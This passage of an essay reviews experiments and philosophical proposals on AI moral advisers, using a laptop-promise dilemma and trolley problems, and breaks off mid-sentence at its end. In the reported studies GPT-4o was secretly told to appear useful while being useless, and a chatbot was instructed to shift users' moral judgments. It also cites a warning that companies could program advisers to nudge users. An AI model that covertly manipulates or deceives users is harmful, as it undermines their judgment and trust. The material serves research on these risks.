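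Landes and colleagues tested whether they do. In their first study, 189 adults in the UK read six everyday dilemmas in which someone could act selfishly or for another person's benefit. One was the laptop dilemma, and another was whether to skip a birthday party for a concert by a favourite band. After each dilemma, participants read four sentences of advice and used a slider to rate what should be done, from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one). Some participants read only altruistic advice and the others only egoistic advice. GPT-4o wrote all of it, but some participants thought it came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy".

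People who read egoistic advice answered about 13 points more egoistically than people who read altruistic advice. Believing the advice came from ChatGPT rather than the philosopher did not significantly change its effect. But participants rated the philosopher's moral advice as more reliable (57.6 out of 100, compared with 51.1 for ChatGPT's) and trusted him more when the advice was altruistic.

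This result alone doesn't show that the two advisers were equally persuasive. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 11 points either way on the difference between the advisers, nearly as large as the effect of the advice. A study of 189 people could easily miss a moderate preference for the philosopher.

The second study was a more direct test of calibration, because participants could see for themselves how good the adviser was. It had 490 participants and four steps:

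1. The participant answered either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car, along with five others that served as filler.
2. She helped to test an experimental system called AdviceAI by asking it two questions of her own about problems someone might face. She also read its advice on one of the filler dilemmas.
3. She rated how good and how trustworthy AdviceAI was, after her second question.
4. She read AdviceAI's advice on the first dilemma and answered that dilemma again.

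AdviceAI was GPT-4o with a hidden instruction either to be very useful or to look useful while being useless. When someone asked the useless version what to do about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, it recommended daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plants. In the last step, though, both versions gave the same sensible-sounding advice that Landes and colleagues had used in the first study.

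Participants noticed the difference. On a scale from −50 to 50, they rated the useful version's advice at 38.0 and the useless version's at −33.4. But their answers to the dilemma moved about as much whichever version they had met. The estimates in the researchers' statistical model imply these average shifts:

| AdviceAI's earlier answers | After altruistic advice | After egoistic advice |
|---|---|---|
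| Useful | 6 points more altruistic | 18 points more egoistic |
| Absurd | 11 points more altruistic | 18 points more egoistic |

The gap between 6 and 11 could easily be due to chance. Egoistic advice may have moved people further partly because most people start out nearer the altruistic end and have more room to move away from it.

A single sensible answer at the end also raised the bad adviser's average rating from −33.4 to 0.6, although participants still said they would be less willing to follow its advice than those who had met the useful version. It would be unfair to judge these adults worse than the four-year-olds in the naming experiments, because the children had only the speaker's record to go on, whereas the adults could read AdviceAI's reasons and judge them. An adviser that has given bad advice can still make a good point, so if participants were weighing the reasons, they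 were entitled to ignore its record.

### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

The third study tested whether people were weighing the reasons. All 663 participants dealt with the useful version of AdviceAI, which ended by recommending the selfish option. Some read the recommendation with plausible reasons, such as the "fair market opportunity". Others read it without reasons, followed by a restatement of the facts to make the text about as long. A third group got absurd reasons. They read that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price.

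The first two groups did not differ significantly. Together, they started at 25.3 on the same −50 to 50 scale and fell to 16.9 after the advice. People who got absurd reasons moved 6.9 points the other way, towards keeping the promise. Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted this reversal and recommend caution about it.

They conclude that people defer to AI moral advice, "but not blindly". On their account, people check whether the advice seems good enough, and move towards what it recommends unless something in it looks incoherent or plainly wrong. This would explain why the bad adviser's record didn't matter in the second study, since its last answer passed the check.

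If this is right, adults trust plainly irrelevant advice less, such as advice about squirrels, but among answers that read well they don't give more weight to the better-supported ones. Current assistants seldom give plainly irrelevant advice, so adults would usually miss their mistakes. They would also fail to notice when a fluent reply sides with the user because she is the one asking.

The shifts were modest, however. Even after reading a plausible case for selling online, the average participant still favoured keeping the promise. Participants also overestimated how much the reasons influenced them. Those who had read plausible reasons were more likely than those who had read none to say that the reasons had made them rethink their answer, but the two groups' answers moved by similar amounts.

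### Whether this was deference

Even if the reasons added nothing, it doesn't follow that people deferred, partly because a bare recommendation can prompt people to find the reasons themselves. The case for selling the laptop online is that it brings in another $100, which participants could see without an AI's help. The message without reasons even repeated both prices. A participant who read "sell the laptop for more money" might have thought about the money again, given it more weight, and moved the slider. On Howell's definition she hasn't deferred, because the recommendation prompted her new view but doesn't sustain it.

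Landes and colleagues didn't check this. They could have told participants afterwards that AdviceAI had mixed up the two buyers, and seen who kept their new view.

A second problem is that the "good" reasons were weak. In the first study, participants rated the quality of the egoistic advice 39.2 out of 100 on average, compared with 78.9 for the altruistic advice. The third study used only egoistic advice, because it had produced larger shifts in the second study. The third study therefore shows that reasons people find mediocre add little to a recommendation. It leaves open whether a strong explanation of what the uncle stands to lose would persuade people more than a bare "keep your promise".

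People may also respond differently to advice to act selfishly than to other moral advice. Someone who wants the extra $100 may treat such advice as permission rather than as evidence about what is right. This probably affected participants less than it would affect a real seller, because they were judging a story and had no money at stake.

The study also can't rule out that giving reasons had a fairly large effect. The published averages imply that people who read reasons moved about 10 points and people who read only the recommendation moved about 7. The margin of error on that difference is roughly four points either way, so reasons may have added nothing or may have doubled the effect.

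Finally, nobody in the study answered the dilemma twice without advice in between. The bare recommendation and the absurd reasons clearly had different effects, since the two groups moved in opposite directions. But it's harder to say how much of the 7-point shift came from the recommendation. If people drift towards the middle of the scale when they answer a second time, some of the shift would have happened anyway, and the absurd reasons backfired even more than it seems.

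In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and four with a control chatbot. Their ratings moved in the intended direction after they talked to the first chatbot and didn't change after they talked to the control. Two weeks later, the shifts were even larger. Landes and colleagues suspect that the effects in their own study would fade, which could also be true, since their participants received only four sentences of advice, much less than a conversation.

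The third study is therefore good evidence that a recommendation can change people's views without supporting reasons, but weaker evidence that they then hold the new view on trust. Combined with the second study, it should still worry designers. It would be reasonable to ignore an adviser's bad record if people were persuaded by its reasons, and reasonable to follow a recommendation without reasons if the adviser had a good record. People who ignore bad records and also follow recommendations without reasons will follow bad advisers. However, no one in these studies received a recommendation without reasons from the adviser that had prescribed potted plants, so we don't know whether they would have followed it.

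### The same question with trolley problems

Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl reached similar conclusions with a much less ordinary dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In the "switch" version, this means diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, it means pushing a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path, which most people think is wrong.

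Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, asked ChatGPT several times whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, depending on the wording and on chance. They then showed each participant one of these answers, attributed either to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser, and asked for the participant's own judgment. In the bridge dilemma, where saving the five means pushing a stranger to his death, 63% of those whom ChatGPT advised to push him thought it right, compared with 25% of those whom it advised not to.

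Eighty per cent of participants said that they would have made the same judgment without the advice, but only 67% thought this was true of the others. The 80% could all have been right about themselves, because ChatGPT's advice needed to sway only about one person in five to produce the gap between 63% and 25%.

Better evidence comes from the judgments people said they would have made without advice. The researchers assigned the advice at random, so these hypothetical judgments should have been much the same in both groups. Instead, they differed in the direction of the advice, almost as much as the real judgments did. People had adopted the recommended view and thought they had always held it. However, the researchers analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. The people they excluded may have paid less attention and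 been less affected.

In the follow-up, *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) kept the bridge dilemma but removed the supporting argument for some participants. They registered the experiment in advance and analysed answers from 1,269 people. The paper later appeared in a journal as *Justification optional*. The table shows how many people approved of pushing the stranger.

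| Adviser | Argument included? | Approved after advice to push | Approved after advice not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

Including an argument didn't make the advice more persuasive. If anything, the gap was slightly smaller with an argument than without. This makes it less likely that Landes and colleagues missed a large effect. It also answers one objection to their third study, because the advice here wasn't selfish and went in both directions.

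Krügel and his co-authors also found no significant difference between ChatGPT and the moral adviser. But the gap is smaller for ChatGPT in both comparisons in the table, and it was also smaller in the 2023 bridge dilemma, where the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI label probably makes people give advice slightly less weight. If so, their judgments partly reflect the lower trust in AI that they report, but the effect is far too small to protect them from arbitrary advice.

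Participants found advice more plausible when it came with an argument. Those who followed ChatGPT's advice also rated it as more plausible than others rated the same advice from the moral adviser, even though they thought ChatGPT had less moral authority. Krügel and colleagues suggest that any advice offers an easy way out of an unpleasant dilemma, and that people then justify having taken it. They suggest that people who can't appeal to the adviser's authority tell themselves the advice was sensible.

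This may be right, but a simpler explanation for the higher ratings is that people may expect less from a chatbot, so the same paragraph seems impressive from ChatGPT and ordinary from an ethicist. The idea of an easy way out also fits the trolley problem better than the laptop dilemma, which isn't especially distressing.

The bridge dilemma shares a weakness with the laptop dilemma, which is that both research groups removed reasons that participants could easily supply themselves. The main argument for pushing the stranger is that five lives are more than one, which is already in the question. The main argument against is that it would mean killing someone, which is also obvious.

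### Studies in which reasons mattered

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*. They adapted Solomon Asch's classic experiments, in which people often go along with a group that gives plainly wrong answers. The participants were 165 adults in Moscow. Those outside the control group heard other answers to 18 trolley-type dilemmas before giving their own aloud. On 12 of the dilemmas, the answers they heard went against what people normally think. Some participants heard six actors on a video call, and others heard a supposed AI with a robotic voice. The AI either just gave its answer or added a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to saving more lives.

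The AI that gave reasons influenced people significantly more than the one that didn't, and about as much as the six actors did. The difference between the two AI groups was large, at 0.80 standard deviations, but each group had only about 40 people. The paper's description of how it measured conformity is also unclear. It counts people as conforming if their answers were close to "predicted" answers, which it says came from the control group, but people who agreed with the control group would have been resisting the AI. The researchers probably meant something else, since their interviews fit their conclusion, but the exact figures are less certain than the statistics suggest.

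In the interviews, people who had heard only the AI's answers tended to dismiss it. One said that it "has not been fully trained yet". People who had heard its reasons were more likely to credit it with knowing moral principles, and one said that its comment had made the situation seem ambiguous.

The participants also wrote their answers down privately. In the group with the actors, 56% of spoken answers differed markedly from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard the AI's reasons. Venerina and colleagues infer that participants only outwardly agreed with the actors, while the AI that gave reasons changed people's minds. It makes sense that people feel less need to please a machine. But participants wrote each answer just after saying it, so the experiment doesn't show that the change lasted or that they could explain it.

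Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, found that reasons also affect which adviser people want. Their 121 participants in the US and UK filled in a questionnaire about their values and then saw three AI advisers respond to eight everyday dilemmas. Suppose that a parent who cares more about the people close to her than about achievement has to choose between a promotion and more time with her children. The advisers might answer as follows:

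- The first shares her values and recommends the decision they seem to favour. She should keep the family time, because being present is how she cares for her children.
- The second recommends the same decision for a reason she cares less about. Saying no now leaves her free for a bigger offer later.
- The third shares her values but recommends the opposite. She should take the promotion, because the money is how she will care for her children in the long run.

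Asked which adviser they would want to consult about a similar decision, participants picked the third kind 40% of the time, the first 31% and the second 29%. So people don't simply want an adviser that agrees with them. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative put in terms of what they already care about.

However, the researchers inferred participants' favoured decisions from the questionnaire instead of asking what they would do. A parent devoted to her children might have wanted the promotion all along, in which case the adviser that seemed to disagree with her was giving her a welcome justification. Participants also chose among advisers and never revised a judgment, so the study can't show whether reasons change people's minds.

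The preference weakened when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, whose results they couldn't see in advance. They moved towards the adviser that shared both their values and their apparent decision. They declined all three advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about who should draft a message for them to check, and 38% about who should act on their behalf. They were more cautious about handing over control than about listening to advice. That is sensible, but it doesn't help someone whose judgment changes just from listening to the advice.

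### What could reconcile the results

The findings about choosing an adviser are the easiest to reconcile with the rest. In both the laptop and the trolley experiments, people rated advice more highly when it came with reasons, but were no more persuaded by it, so they might naturally choose an adviser partly for its reasons too. A company that compares replies by asking users which they prefer could therefore conclude that its explanations are persuading users when only its recommendations are.

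The Moscow experiment is harder to reconcile with the other findings. Reasons may matter most when a recommendation would otherwise look like a mistake. "Sell the laptop for more money" is ordinary advice, so it seems acceptable without reasons. An AI that keeps giving answers most people would reject looks broken, as the interviews suggest, unless it can explain them. On this view, reasons help a doubtful recommendation pass the check that Landes and colleagues describe, but add little to one that would have passed anyway.

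The bridge dilemma is a problem for this explanation, because most people reject pushing the stranger, but 77% approved after ChatGPT recommended it without an argument. Perhaps people accept one surprising answer more easily than a dozen. Participants in the trolley experiments saw a single answer, while those in Moscow heard the AI contradict common opinion repeatedly.

Another possibility is that people in Moscow were trying harder. The trolley experiments were online surveys that took about five minutes and paid $1.25. In Moscow, participants came for a supervised session and gave their answers aloud. Landes and colleagues draw on Petty and Cacioppo's theory of persuasion, which holds that people examine arguments closely when they have a reason to make the effort and otherwise rely on superficial cues. Someone who wants to finish a survey may accept the recommendation because it is convenient,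 while someone who has to answer aloud in front of a researcher may want a reason she could repeat.

A third possibility is that the reasons the AI gave in Moscow told people something new. It sometimes cited principles such as double effect, which distinguishes harm someone intends from harm they only foresee. Few people would think of that principle on their own, whereas anyone can work out that $300 is more than $200. This would fit Boyd's view that what testimony can add depends on what the listener already understands.

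None of these experiments varied effort, surprise and novelty separately, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right. The explanations have different implications for real users. If effort matters most, a woman will probably weigh an assistant's reasons carefully when deciding whether to report her brother to the police, but not when asking about a laptop while she waits for a bus. If novelty matters most, an assistant should concentrate on reasons the user is likely to have missed. If reasons mainly make odd recommendations acceptable, they will have the most influence when users should be most suspicious.

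### Who changes their mind

People also differ in how easily advice moves them. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) gave the switch and bridge trolley dilemmas to 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan. After participants judged a dilemma, the experimenter reminded them of their answer and showed them a video of ChatGPT arguing for the opposite view from five perspectives. Participants read the argument aloud and judged the dilemma again. About 32% changed their answer in the switch dilemma and 37% in the bridge dilemma.

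Older participants changed sides somewhat more often than younger ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the switch dilemma, for example, 39% of older and 23% of younger participants changed sides, though older participants' ratings did move significantly further. In the bridge dilemma, older participants who changed sides scored lower on most of the cognitive tests than those who didn't.

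This does not show that old age makes people gullible. Only 12% of the older participants had used a language model before, compared with 84% of the younger ones, so the effects of age and unfamiliarity are hard to separate. The dilemmas also have no agreed answer, so changing sides may have been a sensible response to a good argument. Some of the switching may not have been about AI, because there was no human adviser for comparison and the experimenter was in the room.

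General trust in AI didn't predict who changed their answer, which fits the other experiments, where people's ratings of the adviser were a poor guide to its influence. How hard people found the decision did predict it, as did how unsure they had been of their first answer in the switch dilemma. Park and colleagues found something similar when people chose whether to use an adviser. People with the clearest priorities, as measured by questionnaire, declined help with drafting in 41% of cases, compared with 16% for those with the least clear priorities.

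Part of the link between doubt and switching may come from the six-point scale participants used to answer. Anyone who started just to one side of the middle could switch sides by moving one point, and people who are unsure of their answers are more likely to start there. Tamura and colleagues also didn't register their predictions in advance.

Still, these studies suggest that how much adults rely on an AI's moral advice depends more on how sure they are of themselves than on how good the adviser is. That can work well when people have good reason to doubt themselves, since someone who finds a question hard often does need help. But Peter, who can't recognise sexism, was so sure his housemates were being unjust that he moved out. He would probably have dismissed an assistant that took their side. An anxious user who has rightly decided to keep a promise, but worries that she is being naive,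 would be much easier to talk out of keeping it.

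## Choosing between a verdict, reasons and questions

A recommendation can change people's moral judgments even when it comes without reasons, so designers can't count on users to compensate when the design gives them the wrong kind of reply. Philosophers have proposed several designs for a moral adviser and disagree mainly about how much of the thinking the machine should do.

### An adviser that applies the user's own values

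*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) begins with someone holding an empty cup. She wants to recycle it, but she doesn't know what it's made of or where the rubbish from the nearest bin goes, so she may well throw it in the wrong bin. Her values are fine, but she still falls short of them. Giubilini and Savulescu think this often happens because people lack information or the time to use it, because their prejudices distort their judgments, or because weakness of will or a bad temper stops them from acting on the judgments they do make.

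The proposed adviser would take in information about the situation, organise it by the user's criteria, carry out the task she set and report the result. Restaurant apps already do this with price and distance, and Giubilini and Savulescu would add criteria such as animal welfare or fair pay for staff. The adviser would store the rules it worked out from her answers to its questions, and could rank all her options instead of naming only the best.

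The result is a conditional verdict of the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this." It gives the user a definite answer without imposing a moral theory on her. If the laptop user has told the adviser that she puts loyalty to her family above money, it can tell her to sell to her uncle, and she knows which of her values the advice is based on.

Giubilini and Savulescu also expect the adviser to make people think. Suppose a user tells it that she is a utilitarian, and it advises her to give half her income to charity. She might decide to give only a third, or decide that she isn't a utilitarian after all. Either way, the advice has made her compare her principles with her judgments about particular cases and adjust them until they fit together, which philosophers call reaching reflective equilibrium. But this works only when the advice is unwelcome, because advice she hoped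 to hear gives her no reason to reexamine her principles or her judgments.

Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, objects that once the user has entered her values into the adviser, she only has to accept or reject its advice. She doesn't need to see how her values lead to that advice, so using the adviser may not improve her moral abilities. Landes and colleagues add that she may feel her moral work ended when she set up the adviser, and may defer to it more readily because the values are her own. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes a similar remark by Nyholm that AI can more easily help people act as if they were cleverer than make them cleverer.

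Volkman and Gabriels (2023) present a dilemma in *AI Moral Enhancement*. An adviser that only applies the user's values may make her "more consistently wrong" if those values are bad. An adviser with its own moral views could correct her, but if she doesn't share those views, she must either obey it or carry on as before. They don't think the first problem is fatal, because many people, like the woman with the cup, have decent values but apply them badly.

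Giubilini and Savulescu would guard against bad values by building in "moral filters". Moral experts would help choose the filters, which would stop the adviser from recommending, for example, that anyone kill or steal. The adviser would then be unreliable in the rare cases where killing is justified, so the developer would have to warn users. Such filters protect other people from the worst advice, but they wouldn't protect the uncle, because going back on a deal over a laptop is neither killing nor stealing. The adviser would still tell a user who ranks money above keeping her word to sell the laptop online.

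Another of their suggestions would help him more. People could share the software with a partner or close friends, so that it accounts for those people's values in decisions that affect them. An ordinary assistant can provide much of the same benefit by telling the user to ring her uncle.

### An assistant that leaves the verdict to the user

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant that questions users' reasons and leaves the verdict to them. Lara later developed the idea under the name SocrAI and defended it on grounds of autonomy.

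Lara understands autonomy as self-determination, not as having many options. Someone so honest that lying never occurs to her has fewer options than a liar but is no less free. An autonomous person has examined the values she acts on, identifies with them, and has the resolve to follow them. Something that changes her behaviour without going through her own reasoning may make her behave better, but it doesn't make her a better moral agent. Lara uses this argument against drugs that would make people more altruistic, machines that people simply obey, and nudges that exploit mental shortcuts. It also counts against Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser, because a user who is free to refuse advice may still never have reflected on it.

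With SocrAI, the user gives a tentative answer first, and the assistant then tests it. It asks whether her factual claims are true, whether she is using words such as "fair" precisely, whether her conclusion follows and whether it fits her other judgments. She defends or revises her answer, and the questions continue. Lara also wants the assistant to help users imagine how other people think and feel, perhaps with virtual reality.

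Suppose the laptop user says she will sell online because her uncle "won't care". SocrAI might ask how she knows, and then whether she would accept the same treatment from him. It would never tell her to keep her promise. Jon Rueda, who co-wrote a paper supporting the design, said in Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* (2023) that SocrAI "won't tell you what is good or wrong". But he worries that people could come to depend on such systems and defer to them.

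Lara's case rests on motivation as well as autonomy. An argument alone may not move anyone to act, but Lara expects people to care more about conclusions they have worked for. This is plausible, though people can also work hard on an excuse and become attached to it.

Lara admits an obvious drawback of the design, which is that many people dislike being questioned. In Plato's dialogues, Euthyphro grows puzzled by Socrates' questions and leaves because he is in a hurry. Lara hopes that users will be more patient with an assistant that acts like a midwife, helping them deliver their own ideas without teaching a doctrine. But Lara concedes that only people who already see some value in an examined life will want to take part, which is a serious limitation for an assistant meant for everyone. The laptop user with a buyer waiting is in a hurry too, and unlike Euthyphro, she can get a verdict from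 another assistant within seconds.

In 2021, Lara thought a human teacher would still be better at conversation, while a machine would process information faster and be available at any hour. Assistants have since become fluent enough to remove most of the teacher's advantage. Lara's concern about emotional bonds has also become more pressing. Lara wants SocrAI to have no human or animal form and not to imitate its user's moods, because an emotional bond would make the user easier to manipulate and more likely to depend on it. A warm manner might have kept Euthyphro talking longer, but in Lara's view he would have stayed for the wrong reason.

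### Authority and inspiration

Landes and colleagues also favour the Socratic design, but they begin with how people learn from one another. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point at the window so that she can see for herself. Similarly, an "authority machine" gives users advice to take at face value, while an "inspiration machine" gives them something to think about.

An inspiring remark, like the professor's hint to the logic student, doesn't have to come from a reliable source. In another of their examples, Sonja, a biologist, and Rahij have a running joke in which each accuses the other of messing up the statistics in a new paper. One day the joke makes Sonja think back over her analysis, and she finds a real mistake that Rahij knew nothing about.

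The remark still has to seem worth following up. Usually Sonja would laugh at Rahij's joke and forget it, but if a colleague trained in statistics asked whether she had run the right tests, she would have good reason to check. A designer therefore has to make the assistant credible enough for users to think about its remarks, but not so credible that they simply accept them.

Landes and colleagues recognise that the wording of a remark doesn't determine which kind of machine the user is dealing with. "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" is phrased as a question but gives a verdict. If the machine instead says that steak is the right choice because it will bring the most pleasure, the user may notice that she has been reasoning this way herself and begin to doubt that reasoning. The difference depends on whether she treats the remark as something to assess.

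This makes their ranking of the designs less convincing. They say the Socratic assistant avoids encouraging deference because it works through dialogue. But if deference depends so much on the user's attitude, she can defer to a question too. When an assistant she trusts asks whether she is sure her uncle won't mind, she can easily guess what it would advise and do that. The distinction is more useful for judging particular conversations than for ranking designs, and applying it requires looking at what the user does with the reply.

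### Several mentors with views of their own

Volkman and Gabriels agree that an assistant should train people's judgment, but they don't want it to be neutral. They point out that the real Socrates was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". He had a point of view, and people learned by arguing with it. They doubt that an assistant limited to logic, facts and clear concepts could show more practical wisdom than a clever adolescent.

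They propose several AI mentors instead, each trained in a different tradition. A virtual Socrates, Epictetus and Confucius would argue with the user and perhaps with one another. The user would decide what to keep, like the co-author and editor of a book that never ends. They say no competent philosopher would tell a student to read only one book, and they want to copy the way moral thinking has developed, through long argument between people who disagreed.

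In the laptop case, a Confucian mentor might begin with what a niece owes her uncle. A Stoic might ask why losing $100 that she never had bothers her so much, and a utilitarian might ask who would get more use from the laptop. Each mentor makes its starting point plain, so the user can take it into account. This is an advantage over an assistant that claims to have none.

The proposal would also make moral decisions harder, which Volkman and Gabriels accept. They think it is a philosopher's job to make things harder, and that people become skilled by struggling with the questions. This is a reasonable view of education, but it doesn't help someone who has to answer a buyer tonight. She may also just follow whichever mentor lets her take the $300. And if the same model plays all the mentors, they may share its blind spots even if they sound different.

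Volkman and Gabriels consider it an open empirical question whether such mentors would improve anyone. They would measure improvement by how clear, cogent, profound and sensitive a person's contributions to moral discussion become. Those are good standards for a philosophy student, but they don't measure conduct, and someone could meet them all and still let her uncle down.

### Three objections to withholding the verdict

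Withholding a verdict can be evasive. If the user asks whether selling online would be wrong, and the assistant would answer "yes" under slightly different instructions, replying only with questions falsely suggests to her that it has no view. Lara finds a similar fault in some of Plato's early dialogues, where Socrates claims ignorance but still relies on a doctrine, and notes that this makes the conversation confrontational. The assistant can avoid this problem by saying that it would like to hear her view first and will then give its own or, if it won't give a verdict at all, by explaining why.

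An assistant's choice of questions can also hide values. Lara wants SocrAI to be neutral between moral theories and to hold users only to standards of good reasoning. But those standards don't determine which of the user's thoughts to question. "Has your uncle made plans around the laptop?" and "What could you do with the extra $100?" are both fair questions, but three like the first would push her towards keeping the agreement, and three like the second towards breaking it. This influence is harder for her to dispute than a verdict, because she can't easily object to the questions the assistant left out.

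Lara's standards aren't entirely neutral either. Lara holds that people must be able to justify moral values from an impersonal standpoint that gives equal consideration to everyone's beliefs and interests. Many philosophers would agree, but someone who believes that family comes first could reasonably reply that this requirement is part of what is in dispute.

Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, warn that a company could program an adviser to nudge people towards whatever benefits the company or its business partners. They suggest that experts certify advisers, that users compare notes with other people, and that advisers always justify their recommendations in detail. The last suggestion works better for verdicts than for questions, because an assistant that only asks questions makes no recommendation to justify. Reasons may not protect individual users much, since they seemed to matter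 little in the laptop and trolley experiments, but reviewers and journalists can check them.

Withholding a verdict can also leave the uncle unprotected, even if the user passes Lara's tests of consistency, clear concepts and factual accuracy. The laptop user could answer all of SocrAI's questions consistently. She might think a better offer releases anyone from an informal agreement, accept that her uncle could do the same to her, and correctly imagine how disappointed he will be. SocrAI would then have no further objection, and she would sell the laptop online. Lara argues that the tests would rule out many moral positions. That is probably true of prejudices that rest on false beliefs, but this user's view doesn't rest on one.

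All three objections are to an assistant that only asks questions, so they don't rule out one that asks a question and then says what it thinks.

### What a developer can write down

Developers have to turn such arguments into instructions. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* publicly describes the values and behaviour the company intends its assistant, Claude, to have. Anthropic uses it in training and gives it priority over its other guidance. The company warns that Claude may not always live up to it and that it doesn't fully fit some specialised models. The document is therefore evidence of what Anthropic wants, but only tests can show how Claude answers moral questions.

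Anthropic's summary, *Claude's new constitution*, describes the company's central aim as making Claude a "good, wise, and virtuous agent" that shows skill and judgment in real decisions, including when it is uncertain about the moral question. SocrAI applies formal tests and Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser applies the user's list of values, whereas Anthropic wants an assistant with good ethical judgment of its own. In that respect Claude is closer to one of Volkman and Gabriels's mentors, although they wanted several mentors so that no single outlook would dominate.

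A wise friend sometimes answers and sometimes asks, so the aim of being wise doesn't by itself determine which reply the laptop user should get. Anthropic can give Claude more specific guidelines, for example on medical advice. Claude is supposed to prioritize these over more general helpfulness, but they must never conflict with the constitution. A developer could use such a guideline to specify when a moral question calls for a verdict.

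### A procedure for choosing the reply

The procedure below combines lessons from the arguments and experiments described so far. It isn't a published method, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The assistant works through five questions in order, and when two of them lead to different replies, it follows the earlier one.

1. Could someone come to serious harm before the user has time to think? If so, the assistant first tells her what to do, gives one short reason, and asks only for facts that it needs to keep people safe.
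2. Would a fact settle the matter? If so, the assistant supplies the fact or tells her who has it. In a dispute, that is often the other person.
3. Would thoughtful people who knew the facts still disagree about the values? If they would mostly agree, the assistant can give a verdict, along with the reason that the user is most likely to have missed. If they would disagree, it explains what divides them and goes no further than a conditional verdict, such as "if you believe this, you ought to do that".
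4. What did she ask for? If she asked for a verdict and the third question allows one, she gets it in the first reply. If she asked for help with her thinking, the assistant starts with a question. But if she then settles on something that would clearly wrong another person, it tells her so.
5. Does she keep handing over questions that she could answer herself? She may have asked about several similar cases, stopped offering any view of her own, or asked again and again for reassurance about the same decision. The assistant then asks what she thinks before it answers, and gives its own view afterwards if the third question allows one.

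The order puts other people's safety ahead of the user's education because she will have other chances to practise, while a serious injury may be permanent. Facts come before values because people who seem to disagree about what is right often just have different information. The fifth question comes last because it only affects when the assistant gives its view, and the assistant may never use it as a reason to keep quiet while someone else gets hurt.

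The third question is the weakest part of the procedure, because people can agree and still be wrong. Volkman and Gabriels give the example of Rosa Parks, who broke the law in Alabama in 1955 by refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. An adviser that prioritized consistency and compliance with the rules would have told her to give up the seat. An assistant therefore shouldn't treat law or custom as proof that thoughtful people agree. It should also consider whether the people harmed by a rule accept it. This matters particularly for current models, because Lazar found that they tend to push users to comply even with unjust rules.

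The fifth question is hard to answer in practice because an assistant that can't remember earlier conversations may see only one request, which isn't enough to show a habit. It may also mistake a careful person for a dependent one. But if it responds by asking the user for her view, a mistake wastes only a little of her time.

### The laptop

The laptop user asks what she should do, and the online buyer wants an answer tonight. Nobody is in danger. The most important missing fact is how much her uncle is counting on the laptop, and he can supply it. Most people would agree that a slightly better offer doesn't cancel a promise. She has asked for a verdict, and there is no sign that she asks for one every time. A good reply would be:

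> I'd keep your agreement with your uncle. He may have stopped looking for a laptop because you promised him this one. If you really need the extra $100, you could ring him and ask whether he'd mind, in a way that makes it easy for him to say he still wants it. Have I missed anything about the agreement?

The assistant gives her a verdict and a reason, and admits that it doesn't know her uncle's situation. The advice about the phone call matters because her uncle may say he doesn't mind just to be kind. The question at the end lets her correct the assistant, for instance if her uncle had told her to take any better offer that came along.

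Here is a poor reply:

> It's understandable to feel torn, and there's no right or wrong answer here. Which matters more to you right now, family harmony or your financial goals? Whatever you decide, I hope you'll be kind to yourself.

The question gives the verdict that either choice is fine, though it looks neutral. It also leaves out the promise and turns the problem into a choice between two things she might want. It mentions her uncle only as a possible source of disharmony.

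Suppose that a month later she asks about a better offer for the spare room she has promised a friend. In between, she has asked about a bicycle and a pair of concert tickets, each time without saying what she thought. The fifth question now changes the reply:

> Before I tell you what I think, what's your own view? It might help to compare this with the laptop. Who is counting on you this time, and what have they done because of it?

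If she answers "just tell me", the assistant should tell her. Her friend may be about to give notice on a flat, and that matters more than whether the user gets practice at moral reasoning.

### A friend who won't wake up

Another user writes from a party. Her friend has drunk most of a bottle of vodka, and she can't wake him. Earlier in the evening he made her promise not to call anyone, because his parents would find out. She asks whether it would be wrong to break her promise. This is a moral question, and like the laptop question it is about a promise, but the first step of the procedure settles it:

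> Call an ambulance now. He could choke or stop breathing, and that matters far more than your promise. Put him on his side, stay with him, and tell the operator how much he drank and whether he took anything else.

A poor reply would be:

> This is a painful conflict between loyalty and concern. What did the promise mean to each of you? How might he feel if he woke up and found out you had called? Is there someone you both trust who could help you decide?

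These would be good questions the next day, when she might learn a lot by working out why she should break this promise but not the one about the laptop. At the party, they waste time that her friend may not have. A Socratic assistant that always waited for the user's tentative answer would make the same mistake. An adviser that applied her own values might too, if she had ranked loyalty first and its filters covered killing but not letting someone die.

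### Whether it is wrong to eat meat

A third user asks, "Is it wrong to eat meat? Just give me a yes or no." Facts are part of the answer. Giubilini and Savulescu quote the philosopher Peter Singer, who lists some that he would want to know, including how much animals can suffer, how farmers raise and slaughter them, and how a vegetarian diet affects people's health. An assistant can help with all of these. But people who agree about the facts still disagree about how much animals matter, so the third question rules out a plain verdict, even though she has asked for one. A good reply would be:

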